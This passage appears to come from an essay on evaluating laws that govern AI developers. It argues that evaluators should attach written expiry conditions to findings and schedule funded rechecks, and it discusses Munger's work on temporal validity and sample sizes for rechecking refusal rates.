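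Pearl and Bareinboim describe the same temptation among researchers in general, who they say prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing things that might go wrong makes an author look careful, but stating the exact assumption behind a conclusion invites criticism.

The political scientist Kevin Munger gives the objection a theoretical basis. In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), he argues that when the thing under study changes quickly, applying old findings to the future can be a large source of error. In a later article, he concluded that researchers generally can't produce findings that apply to the future without making strong assumptions. If he is right, an evaluator who attaches an expiry condition is only admitting that a legislature can't learn anything about next year from the evaluation. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to that article, suggests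 that Munger's conclusion may be too pessimistic for research in practice. Evaluators do know something about what stays the same, and they can expect a company to still have its incident team in six months without making a strong assumption.

Leaving out the condition wouldn't protect the result either, because an opponent can always point out that the models are old. A written condition narrows the dispute to whether one of the listed events has occurred. In the specimen, a new model isn't one of those events, so a company can't dismiss the result just because the models have changed. Even after the finding lapses, the estimate for the original period remains evidence that the law changed conduct at that time. A lapse also doesn't show that the law has stopped working.

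The reply is weaker for findings about a particular safeguard. Some of these will lapse before publication, and the developer could make a trivial change to a filter every month and declare each study out of date. The evaluator can guard against this by stating that a finding expires when performance changes, rather than when the version number does. Iacono suggests choosing a small set of important cases in advance and running only those on the successor. With 50 requests and a refusal rate of about 90%, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the collapse of a safeguard but not a slight decline.

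Evaluators may also be tempted to write conditions so narrow that their findings never lapse. A regulator that commissions a study should therefore agree on the conditions before anyone knows the result. It should also set aside money for the recheck and decide who will do it and by what date, so that a lapsed finding leads to a new measurement and neither side can use the gap as an argument for long.
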